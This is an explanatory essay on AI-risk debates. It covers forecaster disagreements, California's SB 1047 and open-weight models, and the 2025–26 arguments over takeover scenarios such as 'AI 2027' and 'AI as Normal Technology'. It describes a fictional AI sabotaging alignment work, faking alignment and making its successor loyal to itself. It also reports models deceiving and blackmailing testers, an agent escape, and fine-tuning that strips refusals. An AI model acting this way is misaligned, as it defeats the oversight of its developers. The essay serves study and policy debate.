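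The sceptics put the chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, against 40% for the concerned group. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), from 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, presents this similarity as its main lesson. The estimates are close partly because the question was broader, covering major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. But they do show that many of the sceptics had a long timetable in mind and were not relying on the idea that a machine takeover is impossible.

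#### Burden of proof

Both groups thought extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a new technology would end human control within a lifetime, which no technology has done before. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people could build something far more intelligent than themselves and remain safely in charge. Facts about current AI do little to settle this, because each side interprets them using its own prior assumptions.

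Superforecasters are good at predicting elections and wars largely because they start from how often similar things have happened. This works less well when people can't agree on what counts as similar. Extinction looks extremely unlikely if AI is compared with earlier inventions, but quite likely if the comparison is with what happened to other species when humans became more intelligent than they were. Neither comparison is obviously the right default.

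#### How fast the world adapts

The sceptics expected governments, companies and the public to respond to dangers in time to control them. They also thought that killing every human would be difficult even for a very advanced AI, because it would need physical power as well as intelligence, and that many less common tasks would still require people. The concerned group expected a weaker response and less time to make it. This dispute concerns the fifth premise in the chain set out earlier, which the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument had also doubted.

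AI had changed a good deal by the time *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presented the project in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Nobody knows whether the 22 people would give the same answers now.

### What track records add

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. It found no correlation between how accurate people were on these questions and how high they put the risk of extinction, so the scores give an outsider little basis for deciding which group to trust about that risk. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts did equally well. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad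 by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, scored the previous 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. A reader who assumed that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

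| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

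Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, but he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. The researchers in the 2024 ESPAI were much further off. Their median date was about 2054 for an achievement on the level of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers' error of almost three decades is a reason for caution when quoting the survey's 10% as the judgement of people who understand AI.

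Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and he stood to gain from finding others too cautious because he had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. But most of the misses are too large and consistent for his selection to explain. Sceptics who reject the first premise, that companies will soon build powerful AI, have forecast badly. Events have moved at 70–90% of the pace described in "AI 2027", a scenario that many people in 2025 thought wildly aggressive.

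The people who correctly expected fast progress could still be wrong about catastrophe. A catastrophe also requires that control fails, the harm is vast and nobody stops it in time, and a score on a mathematics test is very weak evidence about any of these. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups were nearly certain that powerful AI would arrive this century, yet their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160.

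Faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment or write good laws, and to that extent Todd's results support the worried side. His other main finding, that most forecasters (himself included) correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, supports the sceptics. If AI can solve hundreds of open problems in mathematics while most of the economy carries on as before, the sceptics may be right that the world changes slowly. However, an AI that escaped human control would not have to wait for companies to adopt it.

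No one can score the forecasts of catastrophe in the same way either. If, for simplicity, each group's 2023 risk estimate is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the concerned group would have expected about a 1% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2026, and the sceptics almost none. The absence of a catastrophe so far therefore favours the sceptics by odds of only about 100 to 99.

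## 2024: California's SB 1047 and the fight over open models

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have legally required AI developers to take care to prevent catastrophes. Both houses passed it by about three to one in late August, the first time an American legislature had approved such a bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

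### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. President Biden's executive order had set the same computing threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took over responsibility for the result if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

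Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down, and publish a safety protocol that described its tests. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it needed an outside audit every year. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Other provisions protected whistleblowers and made operators of large computer clusters check who was renting enough computing power to train a covered model.

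The bill defined critical harm as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious enough crime;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

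Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold for a high-impact failure is 2,000 times SB 1047's $500 million damage threshold. A legislator who thought extinction was a fantasy could therefore still vote for the bill.

Only the attorney general could sue for these violations. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations, so a developer that spent $100 million on computing power risked a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation. The attorney general could also seek damages, which might be far larger. A developer that skipped the tests but caused no harm would pay no penalty unless there was an imminent threat to public safety, though a court could order it to comply.

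The bill had been considerably stricter earlier in the summer. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains the main changes. (Calvin was a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.)

| Subject | Before the August amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
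| Lying in a safety certification | Perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Civil penalties when nothing has gone wrong | Allowed | Only for an imminent threat |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a nine-member board |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered above a number of operations | Must also cost over $10 million |
| Safety protocols | Sent to the regulator | Published, with redactions |

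### Who took which side

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill. So did Elon Musk, who called it "a tough call", although his company xAI was likely to train models large enough for the bill to cover. Bengio (2024) described the bill in *Fortune* as a "bare minimum", since it left developers to assess their own risks and mostly turned promises they had already made into law. Wiener's office helped place the article.

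Bengio was replying to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work on image recognition helped start the AI boom. In an earlier article for the same magazine, Li (2024) argued that the bill would punish developers for uses they could not foresee, hurt universities and open-source projects, and do nothing about bias or deepfakes. Li had founded World Labs, an AI start-up that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm leading the campaign against the bill.

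Eight Democratic members of Congress from California made an argument similar to Li's last one. In a letter quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2024), they complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks" and wanted laws against harms AI was already causing. Andrew Ng thought legislators should regulate applications rather than the technology, just as they regulate blenders and bombs rather than electric motors. Yann LeCun warned that developers would stop developing technology altogether if they were made liable for other people's misuse of it.

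ThePrint reported that Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and that Meta thought the bill would make California a worse place to build AI. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill and wanted federal regulation instead. Wiener answered that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). In 2023, Sam Altman had asked the Senate for licences, a much heavier burden than anything in SB 1047. He wanted a national or global agency to issue them, so OpenAI did not strictly contradict itself, but Congress was not close to creating such an agency and still hasn't done so.

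#### Anthropic's two letters

In July Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It wanted the state to make companies publish safety protocols and tell the truth about them, but not to judge the contents in advance. A company would share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had spent months writing its own policy and still found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product.

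Anthropic also answered Ng's point about motors. It argued that courts rightly don't blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer cannot prevent this. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse, Anthropic said, and so has a duty to try.

Liability after the fact is a sensible way to handle a $500 million cyberattack. It works less well for the disasters that most worried the bill's supporters, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and no one would survive an extinction to sue. Only rules that apply before such a disaster can help, even if the state will get some of them wrong.

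The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, as Anthropic had asked, but kept the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the new text "halfway" between its own version and the original. Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added, "we are not certain of this". Newspapers often reported the letter as an endorsement, which overstated its support for the bill.

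### Would founders go to prison?

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes a letter organised by the start-up incubator Y Combinator, which warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". This was false. The draft required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which covers wilful false statements but not honest mistakes.

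Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded most of this in a letter to Wiener and made a better argument. The firm argued that company officers would have to swear to the size of risks nobody could measure, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates useless. The August amendments addressed the complaint about criminal liability but left companies with an incentive to produce long, defensive documents.

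The firm had also claimed that developers would need to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for the listed harms. Lovely points out in *Lies and deception* that developers needed only reasonable assurance, which under the draft "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

#### Would start-ups be covered?

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because many AI start-ups had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to spending on computing power for one model, not to money raised. The firm also predicted that progress in computing would soon bring many start-ups over the threshold, much as 1990s export controls on supercomputers would now apply to a smartphone.

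The bill's threshold depended on cost as well as the number of operations. A model had to cost over $100 million to be covered, so cheaper computing would have taken models out of the bill's reach. Suppose that 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million. If the price then halves, a developer can use 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the bill applies. The committee worried that the legislature might have to lower the cost threshold if dangerous models became cheap.

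The firm's criticism of the fine-tuning rules was stronger, because the text it was criticising set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. But it overstated the law's reach in claiming that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to it. The duties fell on developers, and the draft defined a developer as someone who had done a large amount of training. At the prices in the example above, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have cost $30 million. The $10 million minimum added in August protected small companies if prices fell or a regulator lowered the number of operations.

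SB 1047 would have imposed duties on very few start-ups, but it could have hurt many more indirectly. These start-ups built their products on models that Meta gave away, and the bill might have made Meta stop releasing them.

### The argument over open models

Both sides usually wrote "open source", but most of the models they meant were only open-weight, because their developers kept the training data private.

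#### The case for release

A start-up using an open model doesn't depend on a larger rival that could raise its prices or cut it off. Outsiders can examine the model and report its flaws without asking permission. Li stressed teaching and research, since universities cannot afford to train such models. Some safety research also depends on open models, because people who study what happens inside a model need its parameters.

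Open models also spread power. If three companies control the only capable models, their executives decide who may use them and for what. People who fear catastrophe have reason to care about this too, because it would be an existential catastrophe if most of humanity permanently lost power, whether to a machine or to a small group of people.

#### The case against

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the parameters can train it to comply. The Assembly committee roughly illustrated how little training this takes. GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures, while OpenAI told customers that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth as much. The bill made the original developer responsible for modified versions until somebody else had done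 nearly a third as much computing as the original training, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

Developers also cannot take back an open model once they release it. Bengio gave the example of one that people were using to generate child pornography on a massive scale. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but, in Bengio's words, "we can never go back". A company that keeps its model on its own servers can ban an abusive customer or fix a flaw for everyone overnight. Users still trick closed models into misbehaving, and thieves may steal the parameters, but the developer has more chances to correct a mistake.

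How much danger a model's release adds depends on what people could do without it. The bill reflected this by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

#### How the bill brought them into conflict

Li feared a "kill switch" that would let developers delete programs other people had downloaded, but the bill never required one. Even before August, it counted a downloaded copy as a "derivative" and applied the shutdown duty only to derivatives that the developer controlled. The final text placed the same limit on the duty to shut down the model itself.

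The real difficulty was in the liability rules, which required developers to take reasonable care that even copies they no longer controlled would not enable a critical harm. If anyone can remove a model's safeguards for almost no money, relying on those safeguards is hard to call reasonable care. A developer could still have released a model that was harmless without safeguards, but probably not one that would help someone build a biological weapon once its safeguards were removed.

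Wiener was right that the shutdown rule exempted open models, but this did not answer the objection about liability. Bengio was more candid, writing that for much more advanced open models, compliance "will not be a trivial box-checking exercise", which he thought was appropriate. That burden threatened Meta's business strategy. Training its largest model, released that July, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, Meta would have reached the bill's threshold in about eight months.

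Anthropic's comparison with laptops also applies differently to open models. Anthropic argued for liability because developers can train models to refuse, but people may be able to undo that training in an open model within a day. Ng could say this makes an open model more like a motor, whose maker cannot control what people do with it, while Bengio could say it is a reason not to release the most dangerous models.

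#### Open models in 2026

Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024 that Chinese companies were catching up, and those companies now make many of the strongest open-weight models. A California law that deterred Meta would probably not have stopped a developer in China from publishing its model's weights. This is a serious objection to regulating open models in one state, or even one country, but it doesn't make the models any less dangerous.

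Developers can try to reduce the danger before release, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This protection should last longer than training a model to refuse, because someone who downloads the model has to teach it the missing skills rather than just unlock them. But much of hacking is ordinary programming, which a developer can hardly remove from a model meant for programmers.

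Both sides can claim that events have supported them. Anyone can now download a model that would have been far ahead of the best closed ones in 2024, which is what advocates of openness wanted. But, as Bengio warned, nobody can recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous.

### The veto and the expert report

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and thought that California might well have to act without Congress. But he objected to the bill's design. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it was not based on enough evidence about where AI was heading.

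Wiener complained that the veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. He had a point, because the objection that the bill left out small models is a reason to extend it, and most of its opponents wanted the opposite. Newsom's argument that regulation should consider the setting in which AI is used makes sense for AI that screens job applicants or patients. It makes much less sense for catastrophic misuse, because a terrorist could seek help from a general chatbot that nobody had classed as high-risk.

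Newsom was right that size is an imperfect measure. Within months, DeepSeek reported that the final training run for one of its leading models cost under $6 million, far below the bill's cost threshold. Still, the newest dangers were likely to appear first in the biggest models, and the bill let a state agency update its computing threshold every year.

His demand for evidence raises the harder problem of whether to act before that evidence exists. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the international scientific review that Bengio led. According to the review, early precautions "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities suddenly jumped.

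Newsom asked a group of experts to work out what should come next. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. It recommended several measures, most of which SB 1047 had included in some form: developers would publish more about their safety practices, independent researchers would test models with legal protection, and the state would protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports.

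The group drew on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies knew about harms long before the public did. It also argued that legislators can act before they see a harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. It partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. It considered computing power a useful first filter but recommended combining it with other measures, such as a model's capabilities and number of users.

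The group called its approach "trust but verify". Wiener followed it in his next bill, SB 53, which relied on disclosure and left out SB 1047's liability, audit and shutdown rules. Anthropic endorsed the new bill and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Yet Amodei had told Newsom in August 2024 that disclosure alone was not enough, because a company could publish a very weak protocol and face only public disapproval.

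## 2025 and 2026: takeover scenarios against "normal technology"

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought nobody had enough evidence about where AI was heading. In April 2025, two groups published detailed, incompatible forecasts within twelve days of each other. One group described AI systems taking over AI research, and then the world, within a few years, while the other expected AI to spread over decades, much as electricity did. A book predicting human extinction followed in September, and in January 2026 Dario Amodei published a long essay in which he tried to find a middle position.

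### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who made the text readable. OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. The last column below shows how much faster its algorithms improve with AI's help than without it.

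| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems, but needs careful management | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches top experts at building and running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperforms the best human programmers | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outperforms every human AI researcher | 50 times |

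Progress speeds up much less than the workforce grows. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The pace of progress only quadruples, because experiments need computing power and extra code brings diminishing returns. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's progress every week.

Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training was meant to make it honest, but that part couldn't distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest, except on questions with checkable answers. Agent-4 therefore ends up caring about success and research progress, and treats its other instructions as a chief executive might treat regulations. OpenBrain will trust it to design Agent-5 as long as it appears aligned, so it doesn't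 try to escape and plans instead to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4, built by the fictional company OpenBrain, does better on some alignment tasks when random noise disrupts its processing, which suggests that it has been sabotaging them. But China has stolen an earlier model and is only two months behind, and a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The government later gives Agent-4's successors wide responsibilities. They build a robot economy and then kill everyone with a biological weapon. In an alternative ending, OpenBrain switches to systems whose reasoning people can read and solves alignment, but this leaves a small committee in control of a superintelligence.

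LeCun argued in 2019 that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would build a dangerous machine without safeguards. The developers in "AI 2027" have safeguards, but these produce ambiguous evidence, and competition with a rival gives them a reason to ignore it.

The title misled many readers about the forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but that their median dates were later. Alexander had suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that people read the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably move more slowly.

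#### The forecasting model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model behind the dates. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* focuses on AI's "time horizon", the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The forecasters started it at 15 minutes and assumed it would first double after 4.5 months. In one version, which they gave a probability of about 40%, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

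The doubling times then add up to a finite total:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve reaches infinity after 45 months wherever it starts. A Reddit user changed the starting point to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, and the most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still the middle of 2026.

titotal accepted that such a curve could be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but found no good evidence for this one. The forecasters had picked the 10% without allowing for any uncertainty in it. One of their supporting arguments, that companies now release models sooner after training them, implied slower growth if it implied anything, and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, agreed to remove it. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted much of the critique but defended using imperfect models to make decisions.

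Lifland revised the model, and later conceded more with Kokotajlo and Halstead. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they wrote that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses", since it is unclear what time horizon, if any, would let a company do without human programmers. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. titotal was largely right about the model, though its flaws are not evidence for a later date.

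### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of September 2025 offers no date. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, every human will die. Their case has five main steps:

1. Developers grow AI systems rather than designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour scores well, and nobody understands what the numbers do.
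2. Training a system for one thing can make it want another. Evolution favoured humans who ate energy-rich food, and humans went on to invent sweeteners with no calories.
3. A superintelligence with strange preferences would have better uses for the Earth's matter and energy than keeping people alive. It would not need to hate them.
4. It would win. A chess novice can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict the result.
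5. Developers get only one real try. They can test their methods on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work the first time on a system that could.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that bans further progress towards superintelligence and puts all large collections of AI chips under monitoring. They think governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks the ban, even at the risk of war.

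The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, made some of the best objections. He thinks AI takeover is a serious risk but found the comparison with evolution weak, because evolution had no foresight, while developers can test a model in thousands of artificial situations, see what it does and retrain it. He also argued that imperfect alignment need not be catastrophic, because an AI with slightly wrong goals might also be risk-averse and prefer a modest deal with humans to a gamble on taking over.

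Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, concentrated on the fifth step. She argued that if AI improves gradually, developers can learn from systems that are almost dangerous. Yudkowsky's older writing had relied on a sudden jump in intelligence, and Collier thought the book's case also needed one but included little argument for it. Max Harms, a colleague of Soares, replied that even gradual progress must include a first moment when AI could take over.

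Harms is right, but that moment is much less frightening if the previous system was nearly as capable and developers had studied it for a year, so the size of the jump in capability matters a great deal. "AI 2027" describes a mechanism that could produce a large jump, which the book does not. If a year's progress takes a week, safety tests from last month are four years of progress out of date.

The book's main weakness is its confidence. Each step is plausible, and the third uses the same reasoning as Russell's coffee robot, but "everyone dies" requires all of them to be nearly certain. If each of five steps is 90% likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 59%. That would still be an extraordinary risk to accept, and a reader can reject the title's claim and still support much of the treaty.

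### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI's effects will be small. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, notes in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) that the paper followed the pair's bestseller *AI Snake Oil*.

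#### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, the creation of useful products, early adoption by individuals, and the slow reorganisation of firms and laws around the technology. AI companies can speed up the first stage without much affecting the last. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around small motors.

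AI adoption is even slower in dangerous or highly regulated work. The essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Similarly, a model that passes the bar exam may be a poor lawyer. In an interview summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor pointed out that radiologists are still in demand, despite years of predictions that AI would replace them.

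Alexander replied in 2025 that people don't always wait for institutions, and that many doctors were already consulting chatbots on their own. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, suggests that the "normal technology" essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is right.

The stronger reply is that a takeover requires very little diffusion. In "AI 2027" the crucial adopter is OpenBrain, which sets its own rules and is eager to automate its work, so a takeover could happen even if hospitals were slow to adopt AI.

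#### Intelligence against power

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that greater intelligence automatically brings power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, but are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. AI is one of those tools, so people who use it become more powerful too. The Ezra Klein Show's interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), takes its title from this distinction.

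They also predict that AI will not do much better than teams of trained people with simple software at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. This is a good prediction because people can test it. If AI became far better at both, their case would lose a central support.

The historical comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Humans gained power through tools, but they also invented those tools, which other animals with access to the same wood and metal did not do. A system that could invent and operate better tools than people can might not remain a tool itself.

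#### Control by ordinary means

Much writing on AI safety treats alignment as the only real protection, on the grounds that a superintelligence could get round anything else. *AI as Normal Technology* lists many other controls that engineers already use on unreliable systems and that don't require knowing an AI's goals. They include audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a process when something looks wrong, mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended, and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs.

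Narayanan and Kapoor think commercial pressure will help prevent catastrophe, because a company would be foolish to give an AI important responsibilities before it had proved reliable in less important ones. In their view, an AI that misread its instructions badly enough to threaten humanity would have failed at much simpler jobs first.

That is a good answer to an AI that misunderstands people, but Agent-4 understands them well. It earns a spotless record because it knows that people will reward it with more responsibility. Least privilege would still help against such a system, but relying on its good record would not. OpenBrain also had monitoring that worked, but the company gave up control because control was slowing it down. The argument therefore depends on how companies behave under competition as much as on the quality of the tools. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 also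 shows that even leading developers can get ordinary containment wrong.

#### Resilience instead of bans

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning rules that keep powerful models in few hands. They expect the knowledge to spread anyway, and they think relying on a few companies concentrates power and creates single points of failure, so that one leak or one bad executive could undo everyone's protection.

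They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can filter out the fraud. Similar defences include patching software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing for pandemics from any source. Most of these would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

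Resilience suits harms that society can survive and learn from. It does little about the permanent loss of control that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because no one could recover from it. The treaty they propose is sensible if that danger exists but would do real damage if it doesn't.

### What both camps agree on

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and "AI 2027". Two months later, they published a list of shared beliefs in *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others from the AI Futures Project.

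The most important item is conditional. Both camps agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong" AGI, roughly the kind of system that appears in "AI 2027", and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They disagreed about whether it would. They also agreed that:

- AI would matter at least as much as the internet.
- It would soon reach the top of most existing tests, yet might still fail at everyday tasks.
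- Nobody had solved alignment, so AI should not control critical systems.
- Companies should be more open, and governments needed the staff and skills to understand what they were doing.
- An intelligence explosion inside a company, hidden from the public, would be bad.

The last item is a substantial concession from people who doubt the explosion will happen, and it gives both camps a reason to want outsiders inside the laboratories. The list left out Yudkowsky and Soares's position. Agreement on transparency alone would not satisfy anyone who thinks the next big advance could kill everybody.

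### "The Adolescence of Technology"

In his essay of 26 January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be only one or two years away. He asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing around 2027, with a population of 50 million, all more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking at least ten times faster than people. He wrote that a national security adviser should worry about what the geniuses want, who might misuse them for destruction or to seize power, and how they might upset the economy and society.

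Amodei rejects the view that AI will simply do what its makers train it to do, pointing out that models have already deceived and blackmailed people in tests. He also rejects the view that training inevitably produces power-seeking, which he considers a vague argument mistaken for a proof. In his account, models pick up a range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, and further training selects among these, rather than producing a model that pursues one goal with perfect consistency. He thinks things could still go badly wrong if, say, a model decided that it was in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else.

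Amodei therefore favors moderate policies. He wants developers to train models to have good values, study their internal workings, and publish what goes wrong. He also wants laws that require openness, with stricter rules if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

#### Objections from both sides

Amodei warned against "doomerism", which he described partly as thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who agreed with the essay's core message, objected that this lumped sensationalists together with anyone who thought the risk was very high. Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%, and still at about 20% if Anthropic used a three-month lead over its rivals for safety.

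Greenblatt expected powerful AI later than Amodei did, giving it only a 25% chance of arriving within three years, but he was more worried about it. He thought automated research might soon produce systems far more capable than the geniuses in Amodei's example, and he doubted that present methods would control them.

Yudkowsky rejected the claim that his argument assumes a single-minded machine. He argued that an AI with a hundred goals still needs resources for all of them, so adding goals doesn't make it safe. That is correct, but Amodei makes a better point, supported by observations, that today's models may not pursue any goals so relentlessly. Greenblatt replied that these are observations of weak systems, from which people may learn little about much stronger ones. Collier and Harms had earlier disagreed about much the same thing.

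Other critics thought Amodei exaggerated how fast AI would change the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accuse many AI executives of "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will overcome every legal, social and organisational obstacle. They cite Amodei's earlier prediction that AI would fit a century of progress into a few years. They say some of the industry's fiercest critics share this belief, since those critics try to keep people safe mainly by slowing AI down.

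Kahn (2026) observed in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei had given most of these warnings before, and that the essay was also a long piece of marketing, though he did not think it insincere. Kahn also checked Amodei's forecast from early 2025 that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. This was largely true at Anthropic, where Claude wrote almost all of a new product called Cowork, but in most other businesses AI wrote only 20% to 40% of the code.

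### The pictures against the events of 2026

Both camps can cite that result as support, because it shows an AI company automating its own work very quickly, as in "AI 2027", while other firms lag behind, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The proofs of major open problems in mathematics don't settle much either. They undermine the view that AI could only repeat what people had written, but Narayanan and Kapoor never relied on that view, and mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check.

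A calm economy also fits both the takeover scenario and the "normal technology" view. In AI 2027, American unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year even by October 2027, with Agent-4 running. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) finds that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". That may be true and still be poor evidence about what will happen inside a few laboratories.

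#### Is AI speeding up AI research?

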